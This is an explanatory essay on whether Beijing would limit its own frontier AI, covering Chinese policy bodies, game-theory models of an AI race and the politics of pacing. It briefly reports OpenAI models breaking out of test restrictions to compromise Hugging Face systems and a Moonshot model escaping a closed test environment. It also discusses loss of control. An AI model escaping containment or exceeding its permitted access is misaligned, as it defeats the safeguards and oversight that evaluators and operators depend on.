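# Would China restrain its own advanced AI? The case for and against assuming non-cooperation by Beijing

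## What the question asks and who decides in China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies in the United States and China build them, and since 2023 researchers, executives and politicians have proposed very different plans to slow or regulate that work. Nearly all of these plans meet the same objection, that China would carry on regardless, so the United States would lose its lead and nobody would be safer. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a mild version in September 2026 when he warned that rushed regulation could hand China an advantage (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). People who favour a slowdown often grant part of the point. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that American companies know they cannot slow down alone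 because "China has to go along."

The reply relies on a prediction, the non-cooperation assumption, that Beijing would refuse limits on frontier AI or would accept them and then break them. How plausible this is depends on exactly what Beijing is asked to do and which people in China would have to agree.

### The terms of the dispute

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, rules out a halt to training and asks companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term more broadly to mean controlling when a country's developers reach a given level of capability,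 and includes a temporary pause among the options.

Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each generation shortens the work on the next, and the fear is that the process will move too fast for the people in charge of it to manage. They most want to avoid loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers and operators cannot stop or correct.

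Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, is the most important ingredient of frontier AI according to Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a paper that argues for keeping a democratic lead. For that reason, the United States uses export controls (government limits on selling chips, equipment or technology abroad) to keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can partly make up for a shortage of compute. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distillation and to algorithms first found in America, so it thinks a slower American frontier would slow China somewhat too. An open-weight model is one whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and modify. No government can recall such a model once copies are in circulation, so a rule on open weights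 has to take effect before release.

The argument over China became much more pressing during 2026. On 4 June Anthropic published a report on its own progress towards recursive self-improvement, which CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called arguably the most important news in a crowded month for the company. In July OpenAI models got past internet restrictions during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around the end of July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. By mid-September there were nearly 1,400 signatories, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, proposed three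 steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the proposal. President Donald Trump rejected it a day later because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. By 15 September Chinese state media had labelled it an American containment strategy, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a safety accord, but it is voluntary, and none of the four layers of controls and audits listed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* would limit how fast a company may advance.

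### Five things that count as cooperation

People who argue about whether China would "cooperate" may have any of five acts in mind:

1. Domestic rules against political and social harms. The Chinese state regulates its own developers to keep out, say, deepfakes of political leaders or chatbots that foster psychological dependence. It does this already. Developers must register most new public-facing models and put them through tests before release.
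2. Domestic rules against catastrophic risks. Regulators would require developers to test for and contain dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control.
3. Exchange of information on incidents and testing. Each government warns the other of accidents and shares methods for examining models. Neither gives up any capability. An incident hotline would fall here, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with steps to set one up with China.
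4. Mutual limits on capabilities. Each government holds back its own developers on condition that the other does the same.
5. Slowing alone. One government holds back its developers with no promise from the other side.

The AI Futures Project has drafted concrete rules for limiting AI capabilities. Companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which would leave about 5 per cent for making models more capable. Alternatively, they might be allowed to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group wrote these rules for the United States acting alone, but recommends broadly similar ones, with stronger checks, for an agreement with China. The same rule can therefore be part of a unilateral slowdown or a mutual one, which differ in what each side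 is entitled to expect of the other.

An observer can expect some of these acts from Beijing and not others. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, published *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, after the mid-May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. He expects the most important steps on AI safety to be domestic ones in each country. He thinks there may be light coordination, but doubts it will take the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too." He still considers talks worthwhile for passing on warnings and comparing testing methods. Someone with those views is optimistic about information exchange, open to the idea of Chinese rules on catastrophic risk, and pessimistic about mutual limits, so he could fairly answer either yes or no if asked whether China would cooperate.

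China's many rules on online content show that the state can make AI companies obey, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold back a model for being too capable. Similarly, a Chinese official who rejects an American call to slow down has not, by doing so, refused to report accidents.

Refusing a commitment also differs from breaking one, though the non-cooperation assumption covers both. A government that refuses does so openly, so the other side can bargain, wait or go ahead on its own terms. Defection means breaking a commitment, openly or in secret, while the other side keeps it. People worry about secret defection because the party that kept its word may find out only after it has fallen behind. Bargaining can address refusal, but secret defection calls for verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Leicht and Singer describe the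 science of verification as nascent. A government may refuse an agreement because it expects to have to honour it, while another may sign easily because it does not expect to. If the United States slowed down alone, China could not defect, because it would have promised nothing, and the American risk would be that China catches up.

### Who decides in Beijing

China's AI policy comes from state ministries, Communist Party bodies and organisations that are both. Sheehan explains that the Party holds the real power, either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations. Xi, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee are at the top. Below them, Party commissions steer fields such as cyberspace, science and technology, the economy and foreign affairs. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, including the New Generation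 AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. The leadership treats AI as its own responsibility. The Politburo held group study sessions on it in October 2018 and April 2025, and World Journal's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026) notes that no other frontier technology has been the topic of two sessions.

The leaders set direction and give approval, but they seldom work on the detail of regulation. That falls to the bodies below.

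| Body | What it controls in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Binding rules on algorithms and public-facing AI services; registration and testing of models before release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, national computing infrastructure, the AI+ plan, coordination among ministries |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI, industry standards, much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules |
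| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research strategy and funding; advice to the leadership on where the science is going |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence and secret police; part of the testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls |

The CAC is the most important body for any rule that binds developers. It is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs, so it has close access to the top leadership. For most of the past five years it concentrated on what AI might say about politics, but Sheehan sees a change over the last two. In 2025 a standards committee and a cybersecurity centre under the CAC published version 2.0 of an AI safety framework, a catalogue of risks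 that covers extreme ones, such as loss of human control, at length. The committee's new working group on AI safety is helping to turn the catalogue into technical standards. A third version of the framework came out on 14 September 2026, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents. If China ever adopts domestic rules against catastrophic risks, they will probably start with the CAC. However, it has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

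After ChatGPT appeared, the Party leadership gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) the job of coordinating AI policy. It never announced this, and outsiders do not know how the coordination works or how well. He Lifeng, a former head of the NDRC, now sits on the Politburo and handles economic relations with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Sheehan therefore thinks the NDRC would be a logical leader for a Chinese delegation in AI talks, with the foreign ministry as the likely alternative. Sheehan also finds that, across the system, the officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack power at home, while powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. The ministries could probably handle an exchange of information, but mutual limits on frontier models would affect economic growth and military strength, and it is hard to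 imagine anyone below the top leadership agreeing to them.

The state security ministry has its own concerns about AI. In September 2026, while the foreign ministry was dismissing American warnings as fearmongering, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six major AI risks in the CAC's journal. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that threats to political and ideological security came first, and that Chen named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability. A spokesman's answer to a journalist is therefore a poor guide to everything the Chinese government worries about.

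These bodies share work and compete for it. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued China's first policy framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (Geopolitechs, *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 2026). Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of an AI safety institute that Beijing considered setting up in 2024. The result was an association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC, and it is unclear whether the association has any power that its members did not already have. He warns that such rivalries are very hard to interpret from abroad and that some of his account is informed speculation.

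### How far the Party's authority over companies reaches

Most of the people who would have to slow down work at companies. The companies that recur in the debate are Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing giant, and the younger AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chan judges the three younger firms' models to be nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the four companies is a state ministry's laboratory, but much of the American worry about China rests on the belief that this makes no difference, because the Party can tell private firms what to do.

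Recent events partly support that belief. Government agencies have begun to require leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's report for The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Such controls had long applied to state enterprises but not to private ones. By September 2026 the authorities had extended the travel rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Beijing also made the American company Meta unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore. A state with this much control over companies and their staff could presumably stop a training run. But all these measures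 serve to keep technology and talent inside China so that Chinese AI advances faster. They show that the Party can restrain companies, but not whether it would want to do so for safety.

Using that authority can set back China's technological development, as the leadership has already experienced. Between 2020 and 2022 it cracked down hard on technology companies. Then ChatGPT revealed an alarming gap with the United States, and by Sheehan's account the leaders reconsidered how to balance control against development. Travel curbs can do similar harm on a smaller scale, since ambitious engineers may decide to leave China earlier in their careers, before the curbs apply to them.

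Local governments are a further limit on Beijing's control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2017 plan relied on them, along with ministries, research institutes and private companies, for money and effort. Local governments have sometimes supplied more than Beijing wanted, and at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026 Xi warned against reckless AI spending by provincial governments. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that earlier enthusiasm left national data centres with idle computing power, and that the authorities have since begun to sell the surplus and tighten oversight. Such waste is far from defiance, but a national cap on compute would need an accurate count of who has how many chips and how they are used, and Beijing would have to get much of that count from provincial officials who have data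 centres to fill.

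## The case for assuming Beijing will not cooperate

People who expect little cooperation from Beijing disagree about what the United States should do. Trump and Johnson cite China as a reason not to slow down. Amodei and Anthropic have a similarly negative view of the Chinese government, but conclude that American companies should slow down somewhat while Washington keeps them far enough ahead of China to do so.

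### Opponents of any slowdown

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay came out, Trump wrote on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. In the posts, which Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reproduces, he also says that the United States is leading every other country "by a lot", warns against killing the golden goose, and says that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Vice President JD Vance accepts that the technology carries risks and wants to "regulate smartly", but he has also compared AI companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits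 China, touts US regulatory power*.

Johnson warned against rushed regulation, which leaves room for rules that Congress takes time to write. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a stronger warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute argued that an American moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited an announcement by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, of a road map to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

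Trump's belief that the United States is far ahead is somewhat at odds with his refusal to slow down, because a country with a large lead can slow down a little and still be ahead.

### Pacing from a large lead

In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) summarises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger American security. Amodei therefore wants tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling, and better protection against the theft of models. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He also argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for safety work.

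Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The slowdown that Amodei wants would use up most or all of that lead. The lead at the time of the paper, which Anthropic put at several months or more, might not have been long enough. Anthropic also wants a large lead because it expects that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments would hesitate to impose safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also thinks that talks with China on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage.

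Unlike Trump, Amodei does not use China as an argument against regulation at home. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks. Nor does he rule out agreements with Beijing. By Kumari's account he wants any deal to have strong verification, or else to be so limited that a side that broke it would not gain an existential military advantage. He describes a ladder of possible deals:

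- bans on particular dangerous uses, such as AI-assisted biological weapons
- testing of models for acute risks, and a global standards body
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- a broad limit on the rate of AI development

Amodei considers a broad limit much harder to achieve than less ambitious deals because the incentive to defect could be enormous, so he fully assumes non-cooperation only for that limit. He still rules out a complete stop. One reason he gave in November is that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

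Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts cooperation on more political grounds. When Trump hosted Xi in September 2026, the visit produced steps towards an AI incident hotline and some encouragement of further cooperation. McGuire thinks the relationship may not support much more than this. If he is right, the two governments can exchange information but are unlikely to agree to limit capabilities, even where both would benefit.

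### The five premises

Put together, the arguments for expecting non-cooperation rest on five premises:

1. The country that is behind gains most by carrying on while the leader slows down.
2. Military and economic power will depend on frontier AI.
3. China's leaders think the danger from AI is distant.
4. Governments can hide AI development, so cheating is cheap.
5. Beijing has broken its promises before.

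The premises about gain, power and danger are reasons to expect that Beijing would refuse limits, and those about secrecy and broken promises are reasons not to trust it if it accepted them.

Roussel and colleagues' model shows why a country that is behind might be tempted to race while its rival pauses. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Suppose the loser gets nothing, and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. By the paper's formulas, a leader that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 88 to 97 per cent. A laggard that races while the leader pauses, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, raises its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent. The laggard will race in that case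 unless it considers the catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good.

A bigger American lead has mixed effects in this model. If the leader would win 98 times in 100, a laggard that races alone raises its chance of winning only from 2 to 8 per cent. That fits Anthropic's view that talks go best when America has a large lead, because a modest inducement might outweigh so small a gain. However, a laggard that seldom wins also seldom causes the catastrophe, so it must fear catastrophe slightly more before it will stop of its own accord. The New Indian Express criticises Amodei on similar grounds, since in the model Subversion ends when the trailing country grows more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. How much this matters in practice depends on the actual size of the American lead and how fast China would close it if American companies slowed down.

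The Chinese army's purchases give some support to the military side of the premise about power. According to Anthropic, the army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks. The company also asks readers to imagine that a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities without human help. Beijing could then have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a defence. On the economic side, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

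Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination, and why it should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy and alliances. These are good questions about what a lead is worth, but to predict Beijing's behaviour we need to know what Beijing believes. The best evidence of that is what Chinese leaders say they want from AI, and whether their money goes into frontier models or into deploying existing ones.

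In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a state so ready to suppress anything it considers harmful is not already trying to slow AI research. China censors so routinely that its version of a video game trailer blurred out smoking, dancing and cleavage. An obvious answer is that its leaders do not expect a catastrophe soon, but the absence of a slowdown is weak evidence for this. The same reasoning would show that Washington is unconcerned, since it has not slowed its companies either, and a government that is behind may expect the danger to arrive first in somebody else's laboratory. Official Chinese risk assessments, and any rules that make developers act on them, are better evidence of how distant Beijing thinks the danger is.

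Secrecy is a harder problem for an AI agreement than it was for much of Cold War arms control. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improvement is SALT, the US-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express points out that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which inspectors could tell apart from civilian ones, though they admit this would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The argument about secrecy therefore depends on how well outsiders can count chips and check what they are used for. The charge of broken promises depends on China's record under earlier agreements and on how closely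 those agreements resemble one on AI.

### Why racing looks better whatever Washington does

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard way to express the argument. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to Beijing, where higher is better.

| | United States restrains itself | United States races |
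|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **China races** | 4 | 1 |

If Beijing expects Washington to hold back, restraint gives Beijing a payoff of 3 and racing gives it 4, because China takes the lead. If Beijing expects Washington to race, restraint gives it 0 and racing gives it 1, because China at least keeps up. Racing is one point better in both cases, so Beijing doesn't need to guess what Washington will do. If the payoffs to the United States have the same pattern, Washington will race too, and each country will get 1 instead of the 3 it would have got from mutual restraint.

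In the game, Beijing has no reason to restrain itself without an agreement. It would also gain a point by cheating on one, because signing alone changes none of the four payoffs. Even complete trust in the Americans would not help, since Beijing scores highest by racing against a rival that keeps its word.

Abraham and colleagues reach a more qualified result. In their formal model, two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects safety. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still accelerate.

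### What the game leaves out

The table describes a single round, in which neither side can respond to what the other did. If the two governments instead chose again every year, and each gave up restraint for good once the other had cheated, Beijing would get 4 instead of 3 in the first year by cheating, but 1 instead of 3 in every later year. It would do better to keep its word as long as it valued next year's payoff more than a third as much as this year's. Sceptics can reply that, with recursive self-improvement, a year of secret work might produce a decisive lead and leave the other side no chance to retaliate.

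There is also no shared catastrophe in the table, so racing can cost Beijing a lead but never control of the technology. Suppose that whenever either country races, the risk of losing control costs China 2 points on average, whichever country's system is responsible. The payoffs to Beijing become:

| | United States restrains itself | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 3 | −2 |
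| **China races** | 2 | −1 |

Beijing still does better by racing if the Americans race, but it now prefers to hold back if they do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that existential risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

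*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay of August 2026, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before a country does better to hold back when its rival holds back. It assigns a value of 1 to victory, 0 to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and −*k* to catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building alone has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − *pk*, which is below zero when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). The risk must therefore exceed 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

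This is a serious challenge to anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma and also believes that AI might kill everyone. It weakens the claim about Beijing less, because the relevant *p* and *k* are Chinese leaders' own estimates. If they put the risk at 1 per cent and consider catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if people in San Francisco are much more worried.

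Finally, the first table includes no penalty for cheating. Cheating gains a government one point, so a penalty deters it only if the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than one. A penalty of 2 requires a chance of detection above one in two, and a penalty of 5 requires a chance above one in five. Better verification can therefore make up for weak penalties, and larger penalties can make up for weak verification. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a government's choice when it believes its survival is at stake. Washington has also imposed one of its most obvious penalties already, export controls, and Amodei wants to keep them during talks, which leaves Washington less to threaten or offer.

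### Does the assumption fulfil itself?

Critics object that the United States may produce the behaviour it predicts. If Washington expects Beijing to race, it will race too and try to hold China back, which will give Chinese leaders good reason to race. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies the same, because states in their trust dilemma race only if they believe that others will. With the payoffs that include a shared catastrophe, Beijing does better to restrain itself if it thinks the chance of American restraint is above one half, and to race if it thinks the chance is lower. American statements and policies that lower Beijing's estimate could therefore lead it to race.

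The Chinese response to Amodei's essay gives the objection some support. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, finds it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger", in a letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that it did not cover the leaders who would make the decision.

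People who assume non-cooperation can answer the objection that their assumption is self-fulfilling. In a true prisoner's dilemma, American expectations make no difference, because Beijing would race against a trusting rival as readily as against a hostile one. The objection works only if Beijing is in something like a trust dilemma, which depends on how much its leaders fear a catastrophe. They can also point to Anthropic's observation that Beijing began its big industrial programmes for chips, including Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund, years before the United States imposed export controls, so American hostility on AI cannot have caused that ambition. But wanting to build chips at home does not show that Beijing would have refused limits on dangerous AI, which nobody was offering at the time.

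Those who assume Beijing will not cooperate can also argue that wrongly trusting it is worse than wrongly distrusting it, because Washington can reconsider its distrust later but may never regain a lost lead. That is persuasive only to someone who thinks racing is fairly safe, because losing control of AI would be permanent too.

The objection only partly applies to Amodei's position, because he assumes the worst when deciding how much to stake on a deal but not when deciding whether to seek one. Beijing could do only limited harm by breaking the narrow agreements at the bottom of his ladder, and if they held, they might give each side some reason to trust the other. Even Falcucci allows that the arguments for export controls may be sound, and mainly objects to their prominence. The controls are still a problem for Amodei, because a deal requires Beijing to believe that a country working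 to widen its lead would hold itself back.

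## The case that Beijing would limit dangerous AI for its own reasons

The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and it has long tried to keep every company, newspaper and social movement in China under its control. An AI system that its own developers could not stop would be outside the Party's control too. Some observers therefore expect Beijing to limit such systems whether or not Washington asks. Under this kind of self-regulation, China would restrict its own AI developers without a treaty requiring it to, so Washington would not have to worry about Beijing secretly violating an agreement.

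An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, shows how closely the Party connects AI with its own survival. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes it as the most detailed and senior account so far of how Beijing sees the technology's security risks. Chen called for more Party control over AI and stricter government oversight. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Infobae that officials worry, for example, that a fake video of Xi Jinping making an announcement could cause chaos before anyone corrected it.

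However, nearly all the dangers Chen describes come from people who use AI against China. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) lists fabricated political rumours, social media bots and foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to collect state secrets. Chen also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might restrict technology and monopolise industry standards in the name of national security. These fears give Beijing good reason to censor chatbots, but also to catch up with the United States. The argument for self-regulation holds only if Beijing also fears its own most capable models. Chen did not put that danger first, although official risk documents mention it and Xi has called for measures against loss of control.

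Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, draws a pessimistic conclusion from the article. He told Infobae that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and will never trade political security for an international safety agreement. If he is right, mutual limits are unlikely, but the Party may still be willing to restrict companies at home to protect its own security.

### Experts' fears and official policy

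Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, an AI safety research and consulting group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. He says that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In an earlier op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse attacked the common American argument that caring about safety is pointless because China does not.

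There is good evidence that some leading Chinese scientists share their American colleagues' fears about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 call to pause the training of giant models, and told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. Both help lead the association of safety organisations that Beijing set up in place of a single institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, during which an American group sought and found some common ground on loss of control.

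MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so readers cannot tell from them how common such views are. Scientists who worry about extinction are also more likely than others to accept invitations to talk about it with foreigners. Even if Tse is right about experts, the difference in ranking that he concedes could matter a lot, because two governments that list the same risks can spend their money and political effort on very different ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 of China's AI safety framework responded to recent advances in AI while the Party kept its "unwavering focus" on the content that AI systems produce.

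In an interview with Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, Singer attributes Beijing's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 to geopolitics, including fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He says Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Some evidence of that kind has already appeared. CNA reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, escaped a closed environment in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape such environments and attack real systems. But American experience suggests that a frightening incident may not be enough to make a government restrain AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July,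 employees and executives at American companies called for pacing, and Trump refused. Chinese leaders could also decide that such incidents call only for better containment. Singer's prediction would look much stronger if Beijing delayed or blocked a Chinese model because of its capabilities.

### Who gains from the race story

Several critics argue that the non-cooperation assumption rests on a false premise, that China is already racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most intellectual tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the real race to AGI is mainly among companies headquartered in the United States, and that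 many prominent people who talk of a Chinese threat benefit from doing so.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation based on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples of who benefited:

- According to a New Yorker report that it cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
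- Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

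Companies have cited competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic gives it as a reason to stop selling China advanced chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. When companies use a premise to support whatever they already wanted, officials should be careful about accepting it on a company's word.

Still, a claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it. Altman's story of a secret Chinese project seems to have been wrong, but the chip controls that Anthropic wants could be justified even if Anthropic gains from them. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin rejects much of the race story but accepts that the competition with China is real. To show that the race story is false, critics need evidence about China. Transformer points out that the AI+ plan does not mention AGI, and that Beijing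 has not gathered the country's compute into one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that the AI race lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Beijing's travel curbs on AI staff and their families make that less true than it was, and Alibaba's chief executive has openly announced a road map to superintelligence.

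The critics' picture of China also creates a problem for the rest of the case. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said there is some interest in AGI in China, but that it does not drive Party policy. If so, Beijing's leaders see AI as a useful technology like electricity, which would explain why they are not racing but would also give them little reason to fear losing control of it. Beijing's present lack of urgency is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back on purpose. If the leaders came to believe in superintelligence, they might become more cautious, or they might start the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh says does not yet exist.

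### Two cases of restraint outside AI

The Party has twice in recent years put a sudden stop to work by its own entrepreneurs and scientists.

The larger case is Beijing's action against internet companies from 2020 to 2022. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. Ten days after the speech, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it had listed in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school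 subjects. New Oriental, one of the biggest tutoring firms, dismissed 60,000 people. Chinese technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

These events are strong evidence that Beijing will accept large economic losses when it thinks private companies have become too powerful, and that it can act within days. They are much weaker evidence about frontier AI. Food delivery, online lending and maths lessons give a country no military advantage, so restricting them did not risk letting a rival overtake China. The campaign may even have served China's strategic aims, because officials wanted money and engineers to move from consumer apps to chips and other hardware. Beijing also let these companies grow for years before it acted, and a similar delay could be disastrous with AI systems that improve themselves. Finally, the campaign did not last. The leadership was already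 promising to support internet companies in the spring of 2022, and the gap with American AI that ChatGPT revealed later that year gave it another reason to ease the restrictions.

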